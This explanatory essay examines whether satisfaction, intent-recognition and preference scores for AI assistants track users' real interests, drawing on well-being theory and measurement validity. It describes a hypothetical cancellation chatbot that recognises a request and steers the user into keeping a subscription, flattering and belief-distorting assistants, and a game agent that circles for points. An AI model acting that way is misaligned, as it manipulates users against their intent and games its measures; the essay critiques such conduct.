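# Validating user satisfaction, intent-recognition and preference scores against users' real interests

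## The scores and how they are collected

Companies that build AI assistants, from customer-service chatbots on bank websites to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, judge them largely by scores drawn from users. A satisfaction score measures how content users are with an interaction. An intent-recognition score measures how often the system correctly infers what users want done from what they write or say. A preference score is based on people's choices between competing answers. These scores are quick and cheap to gather, and developers often take a rise in them as a sign that the assistant is benefiting its users.

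Validating a score means checking it against an independent outcome, called a criterion. Firms tend to pick a criterion that matters to them, such as whether the customer stays. The user's interest, meaning what is good for the user, is harder to observe, and people disagree about what it is.

A hypothetical customer pays £12 a month for a video service she has not opened since the spring. She types "I want to cancel" into the company's chat window. The software correctly labels the message as a cancellation request, and the assistant replies warmly and offers her three months at half price. She accepts, types "thanks", and gives the chat five stars. By winter she is paying £12 a month again and still not using the service.

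On most accounts of what is good for a person, the exchange served her badly. Yet by almost any of the company's usual figures, the conversation would look like a success. The question for each score is therefore whether it would fall if the user were badly served.

The example doesn't show that asking people what they think is a mistake. Five stars would have been a fair rating if the customer had gone back to watching, and she could guess better than the company whether she would.

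### Judgements that users give on purpose

Explicit feedback is any judgement that a user gives deliberately, by answering a survey or pressing a button. The most common form is the customer satisfaction score, or CSAT. Finn and Downie, in *What is CSAT and how to calculate it?*, a guide published by IBM, describe a single question about how satisfied the customer was, which a company may ask at the close of a support call, after a purchase or some months before a renewal. On a five-point scale the formula is:

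CSAT = 100 × (number of ratings of 4 or 5) ÷ (number of all ratings received)

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building chat agents, sorts the marks in the same way (1 and 2 dissatisfied, 3 neutral, 4 and 5 satisfied), but its headline satisfaction figure is the average mark out of 5 rather than the share of satisfied customers, according to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*. If seven customers out of ten give a 5 and three give a 1, CSAT is 70% and the average is 3.8. If seven give a 4 and three give a 3, CSAT is still 70% but the average is 3.7, even though nobody was dissatisfied.

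The net promoter score, or NPS, rests on a different question: how likely the customer would be, from 0 to 10, to recommend the company to a friend. Fred Reichheld, a consultant at Bain, introduced it in 2003, and Harvard Business Review's *Net Promoter 3.0* gives the arithmetic:

NPS = (% answering 9 or 10) − (% answering 0 to 6)

The result ranges from −100 to +100. Answers of 7 or 8 count only towards the total number of responses, and an answer of 6 lowers the score as much as an answer of 0.

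These formulas can make the same customers look fairly content or like a liability, even when every figure is correct. *The predictive ability of different customer feedback metrics for retention* (de Haan, Verhoef and Wiesel, 2015) followed Dutch consumers who had rated service firms in 2010 on a seven-point satisfaction scale and on the net promoter score (NPS) question. Across 1,375 ratings, the average satisfaction was 5.14 out of 7, and 48% were in the top two points of the scale. The same sample had an NPS of −24.

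Chat products add a lighter instrument, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each reply. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, uses the usual summary, the thumbs positivity rate:

Thumbs positivity = 100 × (thumbs up) ÷ (thumbs up + thumbs down)

If 1,000 replies get 30 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, positivity is 75%. This score excludes the 960 replies that got no reaction. Survey scores have the same problem, since they exclude people who do not answer.

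The scores rate different things. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one reply, CSAT usually to one interaction, and NPS to the company. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which people rated, from 1 to 5, every AI assistant they had used in the previous six months. Ratings at different levels may not match, because someone can like a reply but resent the company.

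The customer with the video service gives five stars, perhaps a thumbs-up, and quite possibly a 9 if she gets an NPS survey that afternoon. None of these ratings measures whether she got what she came for. A Copilot Studio agent can come closer by asking at the end of a conversation whether the interaction was a success. A yes classifies the session as "resolved confirmed". But she might well say yes to that too, because by then she has accepted something other than what she asked for.

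### Signals that the system logs

Most users never rate anything, so companies also track their behaviour. The system logs behavioural signals, such as rephrasing a request, leaving, or coming back, without asking the user, and analysts interpret them as signs of satisfaction or its absence. These signals cost almost nothing to collect and cover every user, but somebody has to decide what they mean.

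Rephrasing looks like the easiest case to interpret, because a person who types the same request again in other words has probably not had a useful answer. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to search 148,715 multi-turn ChatGPT conversations for follow-up messages that showed dissatisfaction ("revise it") or satisfaction ("thank you"). About 12.8% of the conversations contained such a message, with signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 and signs of satisfaction in only 5,447. These messages are close to explicit feedback, but users write them to continue the conversation, not to grade it. A request for another version is also ambiguous, since the writer may have learned from a good first draft what she really wanted. The customer who wanted to cancel said so once and then said thanks, so the log shows no sign of dissatisfaction.

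Leaving is much harder to interpret. Google Cloud's *Voice virtual agent dashboard* defines an abandoned session as one where the user left before the virtual agent could resolve the call or pass it to a person. But a chat log ends the same way, with a message from the system, whether the user read the shop's opening hours and closed the window or gave up in frustration.

When a user goes silent, the software still has to count the session as a success or a failure. In Copilot Studio agents that use generative AI to plan their steps, a session that times out counts as "resolved implied" if no plan is still waiting for the user's input. In agents that follow fixed topics, it gets the same label if the user ignores the closing question. An engaged session that times out without meeting these conditions, and without a handover to a person, counts as abandoned. The label therefore depends on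 the point the program had reached, not on why the user left. The analytics guide sets the time-out at 30 minutes, but Microsoft's glossary of agent metrics gives 60. According to Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel*, the two products also calculate resolution, escalation and abandonment differently under similar names.

*Automatic Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants* (Jiang, Awadallah and colleagues, 2015) describes one way to resolve the ambiguity, though it requires a study in which users are questioned. Sixty student interns at a US technology company each carried out ten tasks with Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant at the time. The researchers told them to stop a task when they had reached the goal or were frustrated and wanted to give up. After each task, the participants answered questions about how it had gone. The researchers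 then trained a model to predict satisfaction from the sequence of actions in the session and features such as clicks and the acoustics of the voice requests. The trained model can be used on ordinary traffic without asking users any more questions.

A program of this kind is a satisfaction estimator, and its standard of success comes from the ratings used to train it. If enough customers in the training data took the discount and left five stars, it will score the next such conversation highly. Jiang and colleagues say they chose satisfaction as their target because, in their study, it tracked changes in users' interest in the product, which is different from what is in the users' interests.

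Session length is ambiguous in the same way. Google Cloud reports "turns per session", the average number of turns in a conversation. A high figure may mean that people are absorbed or that they are stuck, and a low one may mean that they got a quick answer or gave up quickly. The cancellation chat was short, so it would look efficient on a dashboard.

Return visits improve one score in Microsoft's glossary and worsen another. The "routine adoption rate" is the share of eligible users who were active on at least four days in a four-week window, while "first-contact resolution" is the share of cases that needed no return contact within seven days. The first suits a research tool and the second suits a help desk, but a general-purpose assistant is both. The video customer's first full-price charge is three months off, so she does not come back within the week and her case is recorded as resolved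 at first contact.

Containment rate, the measure on which much of the customer-service industry leans, is simple by comparison:

Containment rate = 100 × (contacts that never reach a human) ÷ (all contacts that enter the automated channel)

Wonderchat, a chatbot vendor, traces containment rate to telephone menus, where call centres counted the calls that no live agent had to take. On this definition, a customer who gave up counts the same as one whose problem the bot solved, as Kaizo's *What Is Containment Rate?* points out. Auralis' *Containment rate* uses a stricter definition, which leaves out abandoned conversations and counts a contact only when the automated system has met the customer's need. That is a better target, but someone must then judge whether the need was met, which is again difficult when the user says nothing. The cancellation chat counts as contained on the loose definition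 and would very likely count on the strict one too, because the user said thank you and gave five stars.

### Intent accuracy and preference votes

Intent recognition comes earlier in the exchange, at the point where the system decides what the message is asking for. The developer takes a set of messages that people have already labelled ("cancel subscription", "change address") and compares the system's labels with theirs:

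Intent accuracy = 100 × (messages given the correct label) ÷ (all messages tested)

Microsoft measures intent recognition with a "topic match score", which records whether a test message triggered the topic the developer expected. For live traffic, where no one has labelled the messages, Google Cloud offers a rougher measure for agents built on fixed flows. This "no match rate" is the share of conversations that matched no intent. It doesn't catch requests matched to the wrong intent, such as a request to cancel that the system files under "billing question".

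The system correctly recognised that the video customer wanted to cancel. The discount offer depended on that label, because the company wanted to show the offer to people who were about to leave. A system that recognised every cancellation request and then obstructed it could still score 100% on intent accuracy. The IBM Institute for Business Value treats intent recognition and containment as separate measures of a contact centre, which at least separates understanding a request from dealing with it.

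In a pairwise preference vote, a person compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects such votes without showing which model wrote which answer and, as Awan and colleagues describe, turns them into a ranking. The customer might have voted for either answer if she had seen the friendly discount offer beside a one-line confirmation that her subscription was over.

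### The decisions that rest on them

The importance of a misleading score depends on how it is used. OpenAI says it runs A/B tests when releasing a new model, giving the new version to a randomly chosen group of users and comparing the results. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. These early measurements stand in for effects on users that may take months to appear.

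Developers also train on such data, so the scores directly shape the product. OpenAI says that its ChatGPT update of April 25, 2025 included an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Shi and colleagues converted users' follow-up messages into 20,281 training examples. In one version of the method, the answer that had annoyed the user became the rejected example, and GPT-4 wrote a replacement to match the preference the user had revealed. A company that used either method to train its cancellation agent on five-star chats would teach it to offer the discount more often and more charmingly.

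Preference votes are used mainly to rank one model against another, and companies use CSAT and NPS to rank themselves against competitors. Two-thirds of the Fortune 1000 use NPS, according to *Net Promoter 3.0*, an article that also appears on Bain's website. The article also describes abuses. Some firms tied the score to the bonuses of front-line staff, who then pleaded with customers for a 10 or offered them free oil changes, and some never sent surveys to customers whose insurance claims they had denied. A subscription company could similarly inflate its score by surveying only the customers who stayed.

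Support managers use containment mainly for staffing, to estimate how much work will still reach human agents and how much money the bot might save. It is a reasonable measure for that purpose, because a customer who gives up takes no agent's time, at least until she calls back.

Marketing researchers have checked some of these scores against later outcomes, often customer retention. De Haan and colleagues recontacted their Dutch respondents two years after the first survey and found that 73.1% were still customers of the firm they had rated. Choosing one of the top two satisfaction points had a real but weak correlation with staying (0.184), as did the official NPS (0.170). In their models, the top-two share was the best single predictor across industries. Morgan and Rego (2006), in *The Value of Different Customer Satisfaction and Loyalty Metrics*, had found average satisfaction the most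 useful, but they were predicting the business performance of American firms between 1994 and 2000. Neither result settles much about users' interests, because both studies tested the scores against outcomes that are good for the firm.

Retention is a misleading criterion in the cancellation case. The customer was satisfied and stayed, so in a study of this design she would count as further evidence that satisfaction scores work. Microsoft's glossary includes a "retention delta", the change in retention among customers who dealt with the agent compared with similar customers who did not. Her unused subscription would count as a gain on that measure.

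None of the scores collected that day would have fallen, but a later one might. *Measuring user satisfaction*, the British government's guidance for its digital services, gives the example of Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone. The online transaction ends when the claimant submits the form, but her experience of the service continues until she receives a decision, so the guidance tells departments to ask for feedback at both points. For the video customer, the second point would be the first full-price charge, or whenever she next reads her bank statement, and a company that earns its money from such charges has little reason to send a survey then.

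## What counts as a user's real interest

A company that did survey the video customer after her first full-price charge would still have to decide what to ask. It could ask how she feels, whether she got what she wanted, whether she would choose the same again, or how much she has spent. Each question reflects a different account of what is good for a person, and her answers could easily conflict.

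### Accounts of well-being

Hedonism, a view that Jeremy Bentham set out in 1789, holds that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. A hedonist would measure the customer's mood during the chat and for some time afterwards, and would treat the five stars as decent evidence of how the customer felt for a few minutes. But feelings are hard to add up. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for language models optimised for long-term well-being, gives the example of a woman in labour, who may be in severe pain and extremely happy at once. The paper also cites evidence that people get used to improvements in their lives, so a lift in mood may soon wear off. A deeper objection is that pleasant experiences can rest on falsehoods. If an assistant tells a man every day that his unpublished novel is a masterpiece, he may be happy for years, but few people would say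 it had served him well.

On a desire account, what is good for someone is getting what she wants, however it feels, so the thing to measure is whether she got it. The customer wanted to cancel when she opened the chat and wanted the discount a few minutes later, so someone has to decide which desire counts. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive", and that a person can click a link without benefiting from it.

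People form adaptive preferences when they settle for what is available. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities and little hope may come to accept deprivation and want less. A milder version of this effect could influence any satisfaction score. For example, someone who has only used obstructive chatbots may give four stars to one that merely answers the question.

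John Harsanyi, another economist, kept people's own wants as the standard for their interests but tried to correct for their mistakes. In an essay included in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he defined a person's true preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he discusses drug addiction, where what someone wants most obviously differs from what they would want on reflection.

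The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's real interest is what a fully informed version of them would want their actual, ignorant self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill abroad and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so a Lonnie who knew this would want the real one to drink clear fluids. This differs from asking what the informed version would want for herself, because a fully informed customer has no use for a reminder that her discount is ending, whereas the actual customer does.

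Nobody can survey the ideal customer, so the closest substitute is to show a real customer her viewing record, the date the price goes back up and the cost over a year, give her some time, and then ask what she prefers. Gabriel points out that somebody still has to choose the filter that turns observed preferences into informed ones. He adds, following David Hume, that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including self-harm. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises the further difficulty that preferences change for reasons other than learning. When people change gradually, adapt to their surroundings or deliberately take up a new way of life, their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones.

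Other accounts list goods that make a life better whether or not the person wants them. Gabriel's examples include health, security, education, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. A researcher using such a list would look at bank balances and medical results rather than opinions. She would find that the customer spent £18 on three discounted months of a service she did not use and has spent £12 a month since. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about such a list than about what it is rational to want. But the list provides no way to weigh one good against another, and a person may reasonably give up some money or sleep for something she cares about more.

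Gabriel lists autonomy as one good among several, but it can also be a standard of its own. On that view, things go well for the customer if she runs her life according to her own judgment, even when she does it badly. The researcher would ask whether she understood the offer and accepted it for her own reasons.

Applied work often combines these accounts. Anderson and colleagues define well-being as the extent to which an interaction supports a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, without committing to any one doctrine. The outcomes they would track include less regret, steady progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. These outcomes will often coincide, but when they conflict, as when a user is glad of a false belief, the definition provides no way to decide between them.

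### What an assistant could aim at

Gabriel, then at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six goals that developers tend to treat as one when they speak of "aligning" AI with people. The cancellation request shows how they differ.

| Target | What the assistant does | The customer who types "I want to cancel" |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | It ends the subscription at once, taking her words literally |
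| Expressed intentions | What she means by her words | It stops future charges but leaves her the month she has paid for |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Unclear: she has stopped watching but has gone on paying |
| Informed or ideal preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | It does what she would choose with her viewing record and the later price in view |
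| Interest or well-being | What is best for her, objectively speaking | It does whatever leaves her better off, even if she would disagree |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | It also considers honesty and fairness to other people |

Intent-recognition scores measure only whether an assistant works out the intention behind a user's instruction. This is difficult, and an agent can follow an instruction without doing what was intended. Gabriel describes an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. But an intention can itself be misinformed, so an assistant that understands it perfectly may still harm its user.

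Behavioural signals are closest to revealed preferences. Gabriel grants that they have the advantage that the system can observe them in real time. But many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, as the customer's paid-for but unopened subscription shows. The system also can't learn from behaviour what people would want in situations they rarely meet, such as emergencies, where a mistake could matter most.

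Gabriel prefers values as the target. He notes that stealing may be in somebody's interest, but that doesn't entitle them to steal, and an assistant shouldn't do it for them. A score could therefore track users' interests accurately and still miss harm to other people. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's notion of values is too vague to put into practice. It instead defines values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are only means to something else. Researchers can then ask users what they were looking for when they made particular choices.

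Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the basic target altogether. Many systems that learn from human choices, they explain, assume that people choose roughly in line with what benefits them, with some random error:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, E[U(c)] is the benefit she can expect from it, and β sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. Psychologists have found that many mistakes are systematic, so a company can't average them out by collecting more choices, as it could if the formula were right. For instance, the framing of a choice and the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains both push people in a predictable direction. If a half-price offer tempts 100,000 customers into keeping a service they never use, the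 extra data only makes the wrong conclusion, that they benefit from the service, look more certain.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' other objections would apply even to people who made no mistakes. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and a choice alone doesn't show which reasons led to it. Some options are also good in such different ways that a person neither prefers one nor finds them equal. The paper imagines someone who must choose between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. A form that makes her pick one will produce a preference she did not have before.

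People who cast preference votes for AI developers usually compare answers on a question such as which one follows the instructions better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the result a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement, since it rates the answer as an example of its kind. It doesn't directly measure whether the answer is good for the user's life as a whole, and the voter may not be the person who needed the answer.

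Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging a general-purpose assistant by the ideal of a good assistant instead. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants and helps her make hard choices without pretending to know the answer. It puts her values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, doesn't manipulate those values, and respects other people. The cancellation agent would fail this standard because it used its knowledge of what the user wanted to steer her away from it. But the standard judges only conduct, and good conduct can have bad results, so someone would still need to check how users fared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the details of the ideal for society to settle collectively.

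### When two selves share one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of one way people's choices depart from their considered wishes. Kleinberg and his coauthors compare an online platform to a host who sees a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

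In the model, a user works through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and two selves share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it. The deliberate self looks ahead and decides whether to visit at all. Four quantities describe the situation:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time that one item takes.
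- q, the "span" of the content, is the probability after each item that the deliberate self still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

A visit has two stages. While the deliberate self is interested, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. Once it has had enough, she would like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of them costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and gives up something else. Adding the stages together gives her expected utility, meaning the net benefit as the deliberate self judges it, and the expected length of her session:

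Expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the utility comes out negative, the deliberate self foresees this and stays away, so both figures are zero. Suppose that W = 1, v̄ = 2 and q = 0.8, and that the platform makes its content steadily more moreish without making it any better:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | User's utility |
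|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The session doubles in length while the benefit disappears, and then the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

If p returns to 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the content holds her considered interest for longer. The average session is again 10 items, but her utility is now 10 as well. A company that logs only session length can't tell this success from the earlier failure. It also can't assume that moreishness is always bad, because content that hooks people may also be more valuable to them. In that case, utility can rise with session length for a while before it starts to fall.

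Engagement can also be misleading even when content doesn't appeal to impulse, because content can keep users longer while giving them less value. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that spreads one complete answer over ten messages would have the same effect.

The platform in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it treats what they do as what they want. A profit motive could make the problem worse but isn't needed to cause it. The paper offers a theory of media feeds, though, and doesn't measure chatbots. Someone who has to type each message has more chances to stop than someone watching autoplaying videos, so p may well be lower for an assistant.

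Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they wanted to stay and comparing the answer with how long they did. The gap would estimate the extra p/(1 − p) items. They caution against simply minimising it, since a person who never visits has no regretted minutes but no benefit either. Their calculation of benefit also depends on treating the preferences of a person's deliberate self as her actual ones, though they acknowledge that one could credit her with two inconsistent sets of preferences.

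### Making autonomy measurable

The Anthropic-led study *Who's in Charge?* tries to define a loss of autonomy precisely enough for researchers to look for it in conversations. It counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgements are not authentic to her own values;
3. her actions, or those that others take on her behalf, are out of line with her values.

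"Situationally" here means given a person's circumstances. A prisoner, for example, has few options but can still understand his position and act on what matters to him. The researchers use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, rather than momentary preferences, and they hold that each person has to discover their own.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by persuading her that the land is degraded scrub when it contains endangered species. It might describe the land accurately but pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment when she would not have done so herself. Or she might understand the facts and want to protect the forest but, short of time, ask the assistant to write her public comment and send one that misstates her position.

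The definition leaves out several things that people worry about. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars because one has GPS doesn't count, since it leaves a person's judgement intact. Deferring to someone else doesn't count in itself either. A person can be fully empowered in this sense and still be lonely or badly off, so the definition is not a complete account of well-being.

If the customer believed the half price was permanent, she was disempowered on the first count. If she read the terms, valued thrift and accepted anyway because the chat was friendly, the problem lies in her action. If she weighed it up and decided that a chance of watching something at Christmas was worth £12 a month, she was not disempowered. The transcript would look much the same in all three cases.

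The researchers therefore mainly measure the potential for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation from none to severe on each of three scales. On the scale for value judgements, a conversation is rated "none" if the assistant helps the user clarify her own values. A user who asks whether she is a good person is an example of "moderate", and "severe" means that the user systematically hands over moral judgement. The researchers also searched for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as a user who returned to say that she should have trusted her instincts. They stress that finding no such signs is only weak evidence that no harm occurred, because people who regret taking advice may never tell the assistant.

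The definition respects the user by appealing to her own values, but a language model has to guess those values from a transcript. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations the classifier flagged as moderate or severe. Whether the users or the classifier judged those conversations better depends partly on how much weight a user's own verdict deserves.

### The case for taking users at their word

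Users know things about their lives that logs don't record. The customer may be keeping the subscription for her grandchildren's visit, or £12 a month may mean nothing to her. In either case, a researcher who dismissed her five-star rating as a mistake because of her viewing record would be wrong. Anyone who claims to know people's "real interests" also has a reason to overrule them, which is the usual complaint against paternalism. The video company, for example, could say its discount offer protects customers from a hasty decision.

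A more fundamental criticism comes from economics. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification" and argue that it assumes each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices.

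Suppose the customer kept the service because the assistant put the discount first, and would have cancelled if it had put the cancellation button first. A purifier has to say which she would have chosen without error. But even perfect reasoning may not settle that, because she may just find the service more appealing after someone has offered it to her at half price. There may be no hidden preference to recover. The criticism applies with some force to Kleinberg and colleagues, who treat the deliberate self as the real one, and to Harsanyi's perfectly informed chooser.

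Robert Sugden developed the argument in *The Community of Advantage*. Collins explains in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which judges arrangements by whether people could agree to them. A researcher who took this view could ignore the customer's psychology and check whether cancelling was as easy as accepting the discount. If accepting took one click and refusing took six messages, the company restricted her choices, whatever she "really" wanted. This test is a useful addition, but it wouldn't detect an assistant that offered every option openly and gave bad advice about them.

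In defense of purification, *The Econ Within or the Econ Above* distinguishes procedural rationality (how a person reasons) from structural rationality (whether her attitudes fit together). If the customer wants to stop wasting money but also wants to keep paying for something she considers a waste, her attitudes conflict. This conflict can be identified without assuming that she has a perfectly rational inner self.

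A simpler reply is to rely on the customer's own regret. If she opens her bank statement in winter and wishes she had cancelled, that is her own judgement just as much as her five-star rating was. Preferring the later judgement requires no inner agent and no expert in how she should live, and it is usually better informed, since she now knows whether she watched anything. The objection to paternalism therefore applies much less to researchers who ask users again than to outsiders who overrule them.

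Later judgements can be unreliable too. A person may regret a sensible decision because it turned out badly, or have no regrets about poor treatment because they have adapted to it. An assistant could also change what its users value in ways that lead them to approve of it, so developers would be judging it by approval it had itself produced. It therefore makes sense to ask people beforehand what they are trying to achieve, and to compare their later judgements with facts they consider relevant.

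Anderson and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for assistants, in which providers would offer an opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being. In this mode, the assistant would give its reasons whenever it pushed back, and the user could overrule it. The video customer might ask such an assistant to stop her paying for things she doesn't use. It would tell her about the discount, remind her that she had not watched anything since the spring, and cancel unless she said otherwise.

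## What it takes to show that a score tracks an interest

A researcher who has settled on an account of the customer's interest still has to show that the score tracks it. Suppose she chooses informed preference, so her criterion is whether the customer, shown the facts three months later, would take the discount again. The score is the answer to one question at the end of the chat: "How satisfied were you with this conversation, from 1 to 5?" Social scientists have spent decades checking questions like this one, because they also study things nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or social class.

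Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, urge AI developers to borrow those methods. They separate four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by "the user's interest". The systematized concept is the explicit definition the researcher picks, here informed preference after three months. The instrument is the survey question together with the rule for averaging the answers, and the measurements are the resulting numbers. Keeping the levels apart lets users and ethicists argue about the definition without understanding the software. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. A company makes the same jump when it asks about satisfaction and reports the result as "helpfulness".

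### Whether the score repeats

A measurement is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when the thing it measures has not changed. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of Tim Clifford, a New York schoolteacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

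To check the satisfaction question, the researcher could ask customers to rate the same chat again the next morning, before anything has happened to change their minds. If many ratings move by two stars overnight, a single rating is weak evidence of how satisfied a customer is. A drop from five stars to two after the full-price charge is different, because the customer has new information. Jacobs and Wallach similarly note that most adults get shorter as they age, so two height measurements can differ without any fault in the ruler.

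Statisticians express reliability as a share of variance, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

Reliability = (variance of the true scores) ÷ (variance of the true scores + variance of the noise)

A reliability of 0.5 means that half the variation in the ratings is noise.

When other people judge the conversation on the user's behalf, the researcher also needs to know whether they agree with each other. Correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, but it ignores differences in strictness. If one annotator gives three chats 5, 4 and 3 and another gives them 4, 3 and 2, the correlation is 1 even though they never gave the same chat the same mark.

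Cohen's kappa measures exact agreement and allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two annotators sort 100 chats into "satisfied" and "dissatisfied", each puts 90 in the first group, and they agree on 84. Two people who labelled 90% of chats "satisfied" at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.11. Satisfaction data is often this lopsided, so percentage agreement alone can be misleading.

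Experts disagree too. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 specialists answer a set of questions about published tests of language models. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and their average kappa was 0.524, using a version of the statistic that assumes guesses would spread evenly over the categories. Their agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect, on questions more technical than whether a stranger was satisfied.

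A reliable score can still be worthless. Poldrack (2020), in *Working with Data*, points out that he could make a personality test perfectly reliable by recording the same number for every answer. A survey form that recorded five stars whatever the user clicked would be just as reliable, but its scores wouldn't reflect what users thought.

### Whether it measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users claim it measures. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree and that researchers support it with several kinds of evidence. Four of these matter most here.

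A measure has content validity if it covers everything relevant to the concept and nothing else. Income alone is a poor measure of social position because it leaves out wealth, education and occupation. The satisfaction question leaves out next winter's bills, and it also reflects the customer's mood, her relief at finishing, and the assistant's manners. It is a good measure of how she feels about the chat but a poor measure of her informed preference, because it leaves out the information that preference would depend on.

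To test convergent validity, a researcher checks whether the score correlates with other measures of the same thing that have already been validated. Agreement with a measure that hasn't been validated proves little, as when a satisfaction estimator agrees with the star ratings it was trained on. Jacobs and Wallach give a similar example from American criminal justice, where the risk score COMPAS uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes. It would probably correlate well with other risk scores based on arrests, and that agreement would hide the flaw they share.

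Discriminant validity requires the score not to follow things it isn't supposed to measure. A researcher could show customers correct and incorrect answers, each in a curt and a friendly version. If friendliness changed the star ratings more than correctness did, the ratings would mainly be measuring tone. They should still correlate somewhat with friendliness, since courtesy does people some good, but only about as strongly as friendliness is connected to the customers' real interests.

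Predictive validity is the link between a score and relevant outcomes that are not used to calculate it. De Haan and colleagues' retention study tested this. The result can depend on which outcome is chosen. Jacobs and Wallach recount an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that picks American patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment will cost. The software uses cost as a proxy for need, but patients with poor access to care cost less than equally ill patients with better access. In one such model, only 18% of the patients chosen were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. Comparing the predictions with health records revealed this problem, which comparing them only with later bills would have missed.

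Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers must re-examine the evidence for a measure's validity in each new context. A satisfaction question that tracks users' interests when they reset a password may not do so when they ask for advice about debt.

AI research often skips this work. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests of language models) from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, and 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. The second figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The benchmarks test models rather than survey users, but many of the same research groups and companies interpret both kinds of results.

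### How noise hides a real connection

If the researcher finds only a weak correlation between ratings and her criterion, the cause may be noise. Random error in either measure pulls the observed correlation towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the criterion)

Suppose the true correlation between satisfaction and informed preference is 0.6, and the reliability is 0.5 for the rating and 0.8 for the follow-up interview. The researcher will observe a correlation of only 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.38, and could easily dismiss a useful score because she measured it badly.

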